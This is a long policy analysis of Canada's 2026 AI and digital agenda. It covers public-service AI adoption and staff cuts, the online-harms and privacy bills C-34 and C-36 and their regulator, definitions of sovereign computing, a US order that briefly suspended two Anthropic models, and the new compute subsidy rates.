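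Cohere's part in this has been small. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, not a purchase contract, to explore uses of its technology in the public service. Hemmadi reported a year later that Ottawa had made some small purchases for pilots or tests from Cohere and from Ada Support, a Canadian company that makes customer-service software. Their cost is unclear, but they fall well short of the "large-revenue contracts" that Pichette had recommended for Cohere, with possible customers including the tax agency and the employment department.

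Published results are scarce. One of the few independent checks appeared in Auditor General Karen Hogan's October 2025 report on the tax agency's help for callers and website visitors. Her auditors asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, and Charlie used older technology than current language models. But the test was cheap and easy to repeat, and the agency could have run a larger one years earlier. If departments published such tests before and after they introduced a tool, taxpayers could see whether the $1 billion was improving services.

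### A public service with 10 percent fewer people

The government is introducing these tools while it shrinks its workforce. In Budget 2025 it planned to cut the public service from about 368,000 people in 2024 to about 330,000 by 2029, or roughly 10 percent. Pringle reported on budget day that the government considered itself "on track".

The federal public service had 345,282 employees at the end of March 2026, down from 357,965 a year earlier, according to *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs* (Pringle, 2026). *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported in September that the parliamentary budget watchdog had counted a loss of more than 23,000 staff over two years. About three-fifths of the planned reduction had therefore happened before Digital Transformation Canada existed. Some 15,000 jobs remain to be cut over three years,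 a much slower pace than in the year to March. Most of the cuts so far can't be due to new AI tools, but the tools could help departments cope with having fewer staff.

Ministers openly link the two policies. Lightbound told MPs in February that the government had to raise its own productivity by "rightsizing", cutting red tape and waste, and using AI "at scale", according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* (2026). When Champagne presented Budget 2025, he argued that the public service had grown faster than the population. Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* reports that he wanted to save $60 billion over five years, and that the government planned to give public servants "made-in-Canada sovereign AI tools".

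Some of the cuts do not depend on higher productivity, because the work has ended. The Department of Finance Canada (2025) says the tax agency will close units that administered the digital services tax, the consumer carbon charge and the related rebates. By contrast, the finance department plans to find savings by automating more of its internal work and expanding its use of AI, and expects no significant effect on its services, according to a Government of Canada list of savings.

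If 10 percent fewer people do the same work, each must do about 11 percent more. In the best-known evidence from a comparable government, the reported time savings were perhaps half of what that would require. In a 2024 trial, 20,000 British civil servants using Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of the working day. People tend to overestimate such savings, and a separate evaluation in Britain's business department found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. But AI has improved a great deal since 2024, and an agent that completes a whole case saves more time than an assistant that drafts an email. An 11 percent gain by 2029 is achievable for routine work, but gains will be uneven. A department that processes forms may gain 30 percent while one that inspects meat plants gains almost nothing, so equal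 cuts across departments would suit neither.

The government also plans to cut spending on management and other consulting by 20 percent over three years, which CP24 (2026) reported would save $900 million a year from 2028–29. Ottawa spent $5 billion on such consulting in 2024–25. Officials say the change will build skills inside the public service, a sensible aim for a government that has often relied on contractors to understand its own systems. But departments will lose both staff and consultants in the same years they are supposed to replace old technology.

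Federal unions object mainly to departments cutting jobs before a tool has been shown to work, which they argue leaves the public waiting longer and the remaining staff with more work. They also want a say before AI changes their members' jobs. The union that represents federal translators made a similar argument when the Translation Bureau planned to cut several hundred positions as machine translation spread. The unions have an obvious interest in keeping jobs, but the Phoenix pay system, which many of their members still depend on, is good evidence for their argument.

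### Phoenix and other large IT projects

Phoenix was supposed to modernise pay for about 290,000 federal employees. The government planned to centralise the work in Miramichi, New Brunswick, eliminate about 1,200 pay adviser jobs elsewhere, and save around $70 million a year. It began cutting those jobs before the new system was running. To stay within budget, managers also removed functions from the software and cancelled a pilot that would have tested it in one department first.

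Phoenix went live in two stages in early 2016. It underpaid some employees, overpaid others and paid some nothing. The advisers who knew how to correct the errors by hand had retired or moved to other jobs, so the backlog grew to hundreds of thousands of cases. In 2018 the auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. The total cost has since reached several billion dollars, many times the expected savings, and the government is still preparing a replacement.

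As with Phoenix, the government booked savings from staff cuts before it knew whether AI could do the work. AI tools are easier to test than Phoenix was, because a department can try one on a few hundred files, compare its answers with those of experienced staff and stop if they are wrong, while a pay system has to work for everyone on payday. That advantage disappears if managers skip the trial to meet a savings target, as they did in 2016.

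Other projects show how quickly costs can exceed the new fund. The federal programme to replace the systems that pay old-age pensions, employment insurance and the Canada Pension Plan had a budget of $1.75 billion in 2017 and an estimated cost of $2.5 billion by 2022. That increase equals three-quarters of the Government Transformation Fund. The auditor general estimated that ArriveCAN, a much smaller project to provide an app for travellers during the pandemic, cost $59.5 million, but couldn't establish the exact amount because the records were so poor.

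The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, has focused on the cuts to departments. In *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts*, Macdonald (2026) counts $54 billion in cuts to most departments over four years, an average of $13.5 billion a year. The transformation fund replaces about 1.5 percent of that. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the cuts fall on grants and programmes that software couldn't replace, and the government doesn't claim otherwise. But it suggests that AI is a minor part of the plan financially, and that people who lose a service because of the cuts will mostly not get a digital one instead.

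A related objection is that better technology may not fix what holds the government back. Viet Vu of the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, assessed federal digital services by their culture, skills and access, and found that they had struggled to meet rising expectations. People still face long passport queues and slow benefit decisions. If the obstacles are rules that require paper signatures, or managers who can't judge a software contract, a better AI model will change little. The fellowship and the merger are at least attempts to address the managers' lack of expertise, and their supporters can fairly reply that waiting for a perfect bureaucracy would mean never adopting anything.

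Defenders of the cuts add that losing staff can force changes that money alone has not, because a department that can no longer keep all of an old process running has to decide which steps it needs. Some managers will respond that way, and others will let the queue grow. Lightbound could reduce that risk by letting departments delay a staff cut until the tool meant to replace the work has passed a published test. With about 15,000 jobs left to cut by 2029, he would have to find savings elsewhere or accept that some departments will miss the target.

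## The new privacy and online-safety rules and their regulator

The government also wants to regulate the private companies that offer AI and other digital services to Canadians. Osborne reports that the budget includes $176.3 million over five years to establish the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The Commission would enforce two bills, C-34 on online harms and C-36 on privacy. MPs have approved the budget, but Parliament has not passed either bill, so the Commission does not exist yet.

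C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is further along. MPs began debating its general principle on 21 October, according to *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026) by Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and frequent critic of the bill. The House of Commons heritage committee then began hearing witnesses. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the responsible minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments pass.

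C-36 would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduced it five days after C-34. In late July, Parliament's tracking page for the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed no second-reading debate. It is unclear how far the bill has moved since.

| | C-34 (online harms) | C-36 (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
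| Who must comply | Large social media services, AI chatbot services, and others that cabinet adds | Private organisations that handle personal information commercially |
| Highest administrative penalty | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | The same |
| Highest fine for an offence | $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |

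### The bills that died before 2026

Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, took effect in 2001, and Bill C-36 is the third attempt in six years to replace its privacy rules. The first, C-11, died when the government called the 2021 election. The second, C-27, was introduced in June 2022 and died when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Prorogation ends a session of Parliament along with the government bills still before it, and a House of Commons committee was still reviewing C-27 clause by clause.

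C-27 combined a privacy law with a new tribunal and an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but the government originally left that term to be defined in later regulations. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), tying privacy reform to AIDA slowed the whole bill. The government kept most of the privacy law for C-36 and dropped AIDA and the tribunal.

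The online-harms bill, C-63, died in the same prorogation. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes that C-34 keeps C-63's seven categories of harmful content. The government left out the earlier bill's changes to criminal and human-rights law, which had met fierce opposition and included a possible life sentence for hate-motivated crimes. It also cut the highest administrative penalty from 6 percent of global revenue to 3 percent. But it extended the rules to AI chatbots and added a minimum age for social media accounts.

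Dropping the most disputed parts makes both bills easier to pass. Without AIDA, though, the government can regulate AI mainly through rules on chatbot conversations and how companies handle personal data.

### Social media, deepfakes and chatbots

C-34 would apply to social media services, including pornography and livestreaming sites, above a size that cabinet has yet to set. It would also apply to AI chatbot services. Cabinet could add other kinds of service that pose a significant risk of harm to children, and Miller has expressed interest in covering large gaming platforms such as Roblox. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists private messaging, search results and online shops among the exclusions.

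Every regulated company would have to build in protections for children and publish a digital safety plan that assesses its risks and how well its measures work. Social media companies would also have to reduce users' exposure to these kinds of content:

- sexual abuse of children;
- intimate images shared without consent;
- content that induces a child to self-harm;
- bullying of a child;
- content that foments hatred;
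- incitement to violence;
- terrorism or violent extremism.

A company could meet most of this duty by limiting how widely a post spreads or adding a warning. It must block access only to the first two kinds of content, within 24 hours of identifying them. The second kind includes sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). If someone posts a fake nude of a student on a large platform and she flags it, the company has a day to assess the image and block it, unless it dismisses her complaint. If she is unhappy with the result, she can go to the Commission.

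The student would get no such help if the image spread through a private group chat. The bill also does less about the tools that make deepfakes. A chatbot operator would have to reduce the risk that its service produces them, but a stand-alone app for undressing people in photographs would probably not be covered unless cabinet extended the rules to such apps.

The chatbot rules are stricter than those in many other countries. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, does not cover some chatbots that interact with only one person, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*. Under C-34, operators would have to lower the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages self-harm or violence, or manipulates users into an attachment that makes them withdraw from other people. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or intent to seriously hurt someone,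 the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human immediately available.

A rule like this could send many people to crisis lines. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ten million Canadians used it each week, the same rate would mean 15,000 people. Not all of them would call, but the rule would help those who did only if someone was available to answer. Charlotte Moore Hepburn of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children told the committee that regulation should come with more mental health services, which are mostly a provincial responsibility.

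DLA Piper connects the crisis rule with the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, the national police. If the threshold for notifying police is too low, officers will receive the private conversations of thriller writers and people venting their anger, and some users will stop asking for help, but companies may stay silent in another case like Tumbler Ridge if it is too high. Guidelines are easier to correct than a statute, but Parliament will not vote on the threshold.

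### Accounts for children under 16

The government intends to bar children under 16 from having accounts on social media services that cabinet designates. A service could get an exemption by showing the Commission that it has adequate safeguards for children. Companies that want teenage users would have a strong reason to make their products safer, provided the Commission refuses weak plans and approves good ones fairly quickly.

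MediaPolicy.ca points out, however, that the ban could start before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can assess safety plans. She also wants the bill to require the plans to deal with addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and safeguards for interactions between users. A delay would avoid checking millions of users' ages for a ban that might last only months on some services, but it would also leave children on unsafe services for longer.

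Enforcing an age limit means checking adults' ages too. Platforms could use search and posting history to confirm that most adults are old enough, but people who seem close to 16 would need to show photo identification or have their face scanned. Companies would have to destroy the verification data afterwards. That reduces the risk of a leak, but does not help someone who has no suitable identification or is afraid to provide it. Advocacy groups have warned of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities, as LeBrun (2026) reported in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*.

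The ban may also face a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In August 2026, a French court blocked France's ban for children under 15. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) sets out the Charter test, which lets Parliament limit freedom of expression if it can justify the limit in a free and democratic society. Canadian courts usually ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked about as well. The exemption helps the government answer that question, but a ban that covered safe services only because the regulator had not yet opened would be much harder to defend.

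Child-safety groups mostly support the bill. Children First Canada said it "shifts the burden to where it belongs", according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. UNICEF Canada called it a thoughtful first step and asked for a duty to consult young people. Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’* that some young people want stronger rules. The digital-rights group OpenMedia, in its petition *Fix Bill C-34*, backs the duty to reduce harm but opposes the ban and the age checks, arguing that safer design could achieve the same goals. Design rules alone would spare everyone the age checks, but companies would have less to lose by delaying compliance.

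After a long study of children and social media, the heritage committee recommended in June that the government ban targeted advertising to children, but it did not recommend an account ban. The government declined to adopt the advertising ban in October, according to Geist (2026) in *The Wrong Ban*. Banning targeted advertising would reduce what platforms earn from keeping children scrolling. It would not require a new identity check for every account, though companies would still need some idea of which users are children. It would do little about bullying or contact with predators.

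### Hate speech and the fear of over-removal

Hatred is the most disputed category of harmful content in C-34. The government chose a civil-law definition based on "vilification and detestation", while the Conservatives want the higher criminal standard of "intense and extreme" hate. The government can reply that the bill sends nobody to jail and does not make companies remove hateful posts. Companies could instead stop recommending the posts. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

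Free-speech critics expect companies to delete lawful posts anyway, because deletion is a safe way to avoid a fine. Meta had revenue of about US$200 billion in 2025, so a maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about US$6 billion, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. For a company with less than about $333 million in revenue, the maximum is $10 million. That could be half of a small platform's annual sales, although the Commission must consider ability to pay.

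The government answers that nothing in the bill requires measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit expression. That offers some protection, but the wrongful removal of a harmless post is harder to notice than a harmful post left up. The Commission could better see both errors if platforms had to report how often they reversed deletions on appeal.

### Personal data and automated decisions

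Under C-36, companies would still generally need a person's consent to use their personal information, which would be expressly defined to include information that a company infers. If a retailer used AI to infer from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, that inference would be personal information, and she could ask to see it or have it deleted, subject to exceptions.

If an AI system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect", the person affected could ask for an explanation and send written arguments to an employee able to review the outcome. For example, a bank customer could point out that a model used the wrong income when it rejected their loan application. The employee would not have to change the decision. Companies would also have to describe their use of such systems in their privacy policies, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill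 C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*.

C-36 defines a child as anyone under 18 and treats all of a child's information as sensitive. It also makes a child's deletion request harder for a company to refuse. A 17-year-old could therefore have a social media account under C-34 and still have a child's protections under C-36.

Companies would get more freedom in return. They could collect, use or disclose personal information without consent for a "legitimate interest", after assessing the effects on privacy and reducing the foreseeable harm. The broader exceptions are meant to address activities such as training AI models on publicly accessible information, according to Fasken. The bill would also exempt data that a company has permanently altered so that there is "no reasonably foreseeable risk" of identifying anyone, whereas C-27 originally required that nobody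 could be identified by any means.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has criticised the breadth of the exceptions, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*. The concern is fair, because the company writes the assessment itself and the Commission sees it only on request. But an AI developer can't realistically ask millions of people for permission, and most people accept consent forms without reading them. Random audits of the assessments would be a better safeguard than more consent forms.

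C-36 covers companies, not federal departments. The loan applicant would gain the right to have a person review an automated decision, but the bill would not give it to someone whose visa application the immigration department sorted with AI.

### The Commission and the Privacy Commissioner

The Privacy Commissioner currently investigates complaints about companies and recommends changes, but cannot fine a company or order it to comply. C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. C-36 would then rename the Commission, set its membership at five and give it the Privacy Commissioner's work on companies. The Privacy Commissioner would keep oversight of federal institutions.

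The Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, one of the five members, would investigate privacy cases and could issue a notice proposing an order and a penalty. The company or the person who complained could ask the Commission to review the notice, and could appeal the result to the Federal Court. For online harms, the Commission could inspect companies, summon witnesses, hold hearings and issue orders with the force of a Federal Court order.

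C-27 would have given penalties and appeals to a separate tribunal. Having the Commission do everything should be quicker, but its members would be reviewing a colleague's work. Assigning each review to members who had no part in the investigation would help, though with only five members there would be few to choose from.

Privacy advocates object more strongly to the loss of independence. The Privacy Commissioner reports directly to Parliament, while the Commission would report through a minister. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* identifies that minister as Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. The Commission would also have to consider economic growth, innovation and Canada's trade obligations when enforcing the privacy law. The objection is stronger because the federal government plans to take a stake in Cohere, a company the Commission would regulate.

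The government argues that a single regulator will be more consistent on problems that involve both privacy and safety, such as age checks (Government of Canada, 2026). A more reliable age check often requires more personal data, so two regulators could give a platform contradictory instructions. But they would have to argue in public, while a single commission could settle the conflict privately in favour of safety. MPs could keep most of the consistency by giving the Privacy Commissioner the new powers and requiring the two regulators to write joint rules on age checks.

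### Whether $35 million a year is enough

The budget money for the new Commission averages $35.3 million a year. In 2024 the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that the regulatory bodies in C-63 would cost $201 million over five years and eventually employ about 330 people. The Commission would get 12 percent less than that cost estimate and would also have to enforce a privacy law. The Privacy Commissioner's office has recently cost a little over $30 million a year, although part of that pays for overseeing federal departments.

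Australia's eSafety Commissioner is probably the closest comparison abroad. In 2023 the Australian government raised the commissioner's base funding to A$42.5 million a year, or roughly C$40 million. That is nearly C$1.50 per person, compared with about 85 cents in Canada, and Australia has a separate privacy regulator. In Britain, the National Audit Office's 2023 figures for Ofcom imply much higher online-safety spending, about £56 million (around C$100 million) a year in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

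The Canadian average may understate what the Commission will have once it is running, because a new body usually spends little in its first year. C-34 would also let cabinet charge companies for the cost of regulating them. It is unclear whether the $176.3 million accounts for those charges. The companies can afford the charges, but the Commission will need engineers and lawyers before the charges bring in much money.

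### When the duties would start

Cabinet would decide when C-34's duties take effect and could start them at different times. In June, DLA Piper said full implementation was probably several years away. C-36 would have to wait until the Commission is in place, which requires C-34 to pass first. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the privacy law will take effect in about 2030. Until then, companies would remain under PIPEDA, whose regulator cannot fine them.

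Geist counts roughly 50 key decisions that C-34 leaves to cabinet and the Commission. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that one MP defended this in the House by claiming that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages. The defence works for technical details that will change with the technology, such as how accurate a face scan must be. It is weaker for which companies the law covers and what earns an exemption from the ban, because Parliament could settle the principles behind both in a few pages.

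### The platforms and the United States

Large platforms have responded politely in public. The *Question Period Note* quotes Google as "committed to working with the federal government" on higher safety standards, and Meta said it was assessing the bill. These are first reactions that officials collected for a minister, so they probably understate the companies' objections. DLA Piper raises practical questions that any platform would face, including how many adults an age check is allowed to exclude by mistake. The government can reasonably answer that the regulations will settle these points, but companies can't design systems that comply until those regulations are written.

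It is unclear whether the United States has formally objected to either bill. The US has good leverage if it does, since Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Most of the companies that C-34 would affect are American. Canada says the law would treat all regulated services equally, wherever they are based. That is a decent legal argument, but it may not matter much to an administration that judges laws according to which companies pay the fines. C-36's instruction to consider trade obligations could give companies another argument against strict enforcement.

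### The most capable models and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Neither bill imposes general safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. A company would not have to test a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, report a serious failure inside its laboratory, or delay a release that its own staff considered dangerous. C-34 would apply if the company offered the model to the public as a regulated chatbot, but its duties concern harmful content and behaviour towards users. Even those duties might not cover business tools, such as software that searches a bank's files. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* includes the ability to simulate sustained human-like relationships in its description of a chatbot service, and such software may not fit that description.

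Canada could regulate these developers even though nearly all of them are abroad, where it has little influence. C-34 would already regulate foreign chatbots because Canadians can use them, and the European Union imposes testing and incident-reporting duties on the most capable models, whatever country they come from. A better argument for leaving the developers alone is that regulating them is politically risky, since AIDA contributed to the failure of C-27. But a narrower law that applied only to the few companies building the largest models would avoid much of the vagueness that hurt AIDA.

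For now this work falls to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the Trudeau government launched in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Cohere has promised to keep working with the institute, but it is only one company and does not make the most capable models. NetNewsLedger reported that the budget also funds AI governance, but it is unclear how much money this involves or whether any of it will go to the institute.

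## After the budget: which computing counts as sovereign

On 12 November 2026, a week after the budget, the Canadian Shield Institute objected that the government had promised 500 megawatts of "sovereign" computing without defining the term. Osborne added in the institute's response that Canada does not have "the best track record" of keeping the dominant American providers out of computing it calls sovereign. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run data centres in Canada, so a loose definition could give them a share of the new federal guarantees.

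### What earlier programmes allowed

Osborne is mostly right about the record. When the AI Compute Access Fund opened in 2025, ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) defined a Canadian provider as a company incorporated in Canada that kept its machines and data there. In a note, it also counted multinationals with a Canadian entity as domestic if they kept their machines and data in Canada. A startup that rented chips in Amazon's Montreal data centres could therefore get the higher subsidy rate. The fund also paid half the bill for computing outside Canada, although ISED planned to end that in April 2027.

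Officials had not tried to exclude American companies. The fund's main purpose was to make computing cheaper, and one of its stated objectives was to support "a diverse range of external compute suppliers".

The federal award of up to $240 million for Cohere's computing at CoreWeave's data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, is a more awkward precedent. CoreWeave is much smaller than Amazon and is not one of the dominant providers Osborne had in mind, but it is an American company, and it controls the machines and earns the revenue. The government could answer that it was supporting Cohere, the customer. *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (Government of Canada, 2024) gave the programme's aim as "to grow Canadian AI champions", and Cohere is a Canadian AI champion regardless of who owns the data centre. Still, an American developer that wanted federal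 guarantees could cite the Cambridge award and ask why its own site should be treated differently.

The public supercomputer is the main exception. Only Canadian non-profit organisations and post-secondary institutions can lead a bid for it. Ottawa has set fairly strict rules for the machine it is paying to build, and much looser ones for helping companies buy commercial computing.

### What "sovereign" can mean

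People who argue about sovereign computing are often asking different questions:

- **Location:** are the machines and the data in Canada?
- **Ownership:** do Canadians own the company that runs them?
- **Law:** can a foreign court force someone to hand over the data?
- **Operations:** who can change, suspend or switch off the service?
- **Supply:** who makes the chips and software, and could they stop selling them?

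The government has its own version of this list. Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, quotes a Shared Services Canada briefing note that groups the questions under technology, operations and data. The note's standard is that data should remain "under the jurisdiction and control of the country". MacMillan, in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, finds that the 2024 strategy implies another test, that data should travel over Canadian networks. This matters in practice because internet traffic between two Canadian cities often passes through the United States. He also points out that the strategy's implied definition leaves out the supply of hardware.

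Location is by far the easiest of these to check. Putting the machines in Canada creates construction work and some tax revenue and places them under the jurisdiction of Canadian courts, but it does little to prevent foreign courts from ordering disclosure of the data.

### The US CLOUD Act

Most arguments about foreign law concern the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. American investigators had obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress then required communications and cloud companies to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

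Investigators still need a legal order, which for the contents of emails or files is usually a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The act does not give the US government a permanent connection to anyone's servers or let officials shut down a service.

According to Geist, the act's reach depends on whether a company has strong enough ties to the United States to fall under a US court's authority and whether it holds or controls the records, not on who owns the company. For example, if a Toronto hospital stores patient files with a Canadian cloud company that also has customers and staff in Virginia, a US court might decide that the Virginia business brings the company under its authority and order it to produce the files from Toronto. The company could object that this would break Canadian privacy law, but the judge could still require the files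 after weighing the objection. If the company did no business in the United States, American prosecutors would normally have to ask Canada for help under a treaty, and a Canadian judge would review the request.

Encryption can protect the hospital's data better than the cloud company's nationality can. If only the hospital holds the keys, the company can hand over only encrypted files. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a chip normally has to work on readable data. Some newer AI chips reduce this problem by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's American designer.

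Canada makes similar demands of foreign companies. In 2025 an Ontario judge ordered OVHcloud, a French company, to give the RCMP customer data from servers outside Canada. The Treasury Board's digital sovereignty framework states that choosing a Canadian supplier or storing data in Canada "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts". It says the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

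### Three cases

The table applies the five tests to an American cloud company, a Canadian telecom and Cohere. Cohere makes models and doesn't sell data-centre capacity, so its column covers the case where a Canadian customer runs a Cohere model on its own machines.

| Test | Amazon data centre in Montreal | Bell or TELUS data centre with Nvidia chips | Cohere model on a Canadian customer's machines |
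|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| Ownership | American | Canadian | Canadian company with large foreign investors |
| Foreign law | CLOUD Act applies | CLOUD Act may apply | Cohere may receive an order but doesn't hold the data |
| Operations | American parent has the final say | Canadian operator | Customer |
| Supply | Mostly American technology | American chips and much of the software | Canadian model on American chips |

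Amazon passes only the first test. Its Canadian staff may run the site well and follow Canadian law, but the parent company controls the software, and a US court can give the parent orders.

The telecoms do much better on ownership. Canadian law requires Canadians to hold at least 80 percent of the voting shares of a large telecom carrier, and a regulator enforces that rule. The legal test is harder for them to meet because they do business in the United States. Bell's parent company bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States, in 2025, and TELUS sells digital services to American businesses. A US court would have to decide whether those ties were enough for it to demand files held in a Canadian data centre, but neither company can promise that they aren't.

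Dependence on Nvidia's chips would cause harm more slowly. A data centre that already has them could keep running if the US government banned new sales, but it would fall behind as competitors bought newer ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The rule exempted Canada and other close allies, but Canada could not count on an exemption from a future rule.

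Whether Cohere's models count as sovereign depends heavily on where the customer runs them. If a bank installs a model on its own machines, it keeps its files, and no shareholder can switch the model off there unless the software has to connect to Cohere to keep running. If the bank uses a version hosted on CoreWeave's machines, it depends on an American operator. Cohere's German and American investors matter more for future models. If Cohere moved its research to Germany, the bank's current model would keep working, but the next one would come from abroad. The federal stake of about 4.5 percent would not determine who controls the company, and Cohere has not disclosed whether Canadians own most of its shares.

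Companies can pass more of the tests by working together. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reported in June that four Canadian companies would build sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada. A Cohere model in a Bell data centre would pass the location and operations tests and do fairly well on ownership, but it would still need foreign chips, like every large AI data centre in Canada. If the government required all five kinds of sovereignty, nothing would qualify, so it has to decide which ones it is willing to pay for.

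### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a US order tested Canadian companies' dependence on American AI. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend its two newest models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the company turned off the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that the decision "sent shockwaves through tech".

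Most of what is publicly known about the order comes from Anthropic, because the US government did not release the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic said the concern began when Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

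The ban lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic said Fable 5 was widely available again. But Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the company was restoring Mythos 5, its most powerful model, only to selected US-based organisations that the US government had approved. Organisations based in Canada therefore still had no access to it after the ban ended.

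Using data centres in Canada, or ones owned by Canadians, would not have prevented this. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, and those regions include Amazon's Canadian data centres. A Canadian-owned data centre could not have kept the models running either, because Anthropic does not give out copies of them. The episode is better evidence for supporting Cohere, or for using models that anyone can download, than for building 500 megawatts of sovereign computing.

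The June episode supports the case for sovereign computing only indirectly. If the US government can restrict a model as an export, it might one day restrict rented time on advanced chips too, and an American company would have to comply even at its Canadian sites. The episode is also limited as evidence. The two models were only days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and a Canadian company that needed the best available model would probably have switched to another American one, since Cohere's models were weaker.

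### The new subsidy rate of 26 November 2026

Two weeks after Osborne's objection, the government defined a sovereign provider, but only for the AI Compute Access Fund. Solomon announced in Toronto that the fund would pay up to 80 percent of a company's eligible computing costs if the provider qualified as sovereign. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reported that the limit would be 50 percent if the provider was a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. In the fund's first phase, both kinds of provider had qualified for 67 percent.

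The change makes a large difference to a startup with a $1 million bill:

| Provider | Fund paid under the 2025 rules | Startup paid | Fund pays under the new rules | Startup pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, in Canada | $667,000 | $333,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company | $667,000 | $333,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

These rates are maximums, and ISED could approve less. A startup that stayed with a sovereign provider would pay 40 percent less than before, and one that stayed with Amazon would pay 50 percent more. Under the 2025 guide, companies had to pay the full bill first and claim the money back. If that rule still applies, a startup needs $1 million in cash or credit to receive its $800,000.

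The gap between the rates gives Canadian-owned providers a lot of room to charge more. The startup pays the same either way when

Canadian provider's price ÷ foreign subsidiary's price = (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.5

So if Amazon charged $1 million, a Canadian provider could charge $2.5 million for the same computing and the startup would still pay $500,000, but the government would pay $2 million instead of $500,000. Competition between Canadian providers should keep prices well below $2.5 million, but they have little reason to compete hard while capacity is scarce. ISED could protect taxpayers by checking each quote against market prices before it approves a project.

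The expansion added $700 million to the fund's original $300 million. The government has so far committed a little over $118 million of the original amount to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each. Riehl reported that this includes more than $52 million for 45 companies announced on 26 November, among them Solink, which makes video surveillance technology, and the virtual healthcare company myStoria. These awards came from the first phase, when American companies' Canadian data centres still qualified for the higher rate. It is unclear how much of the money will go to those data centres.

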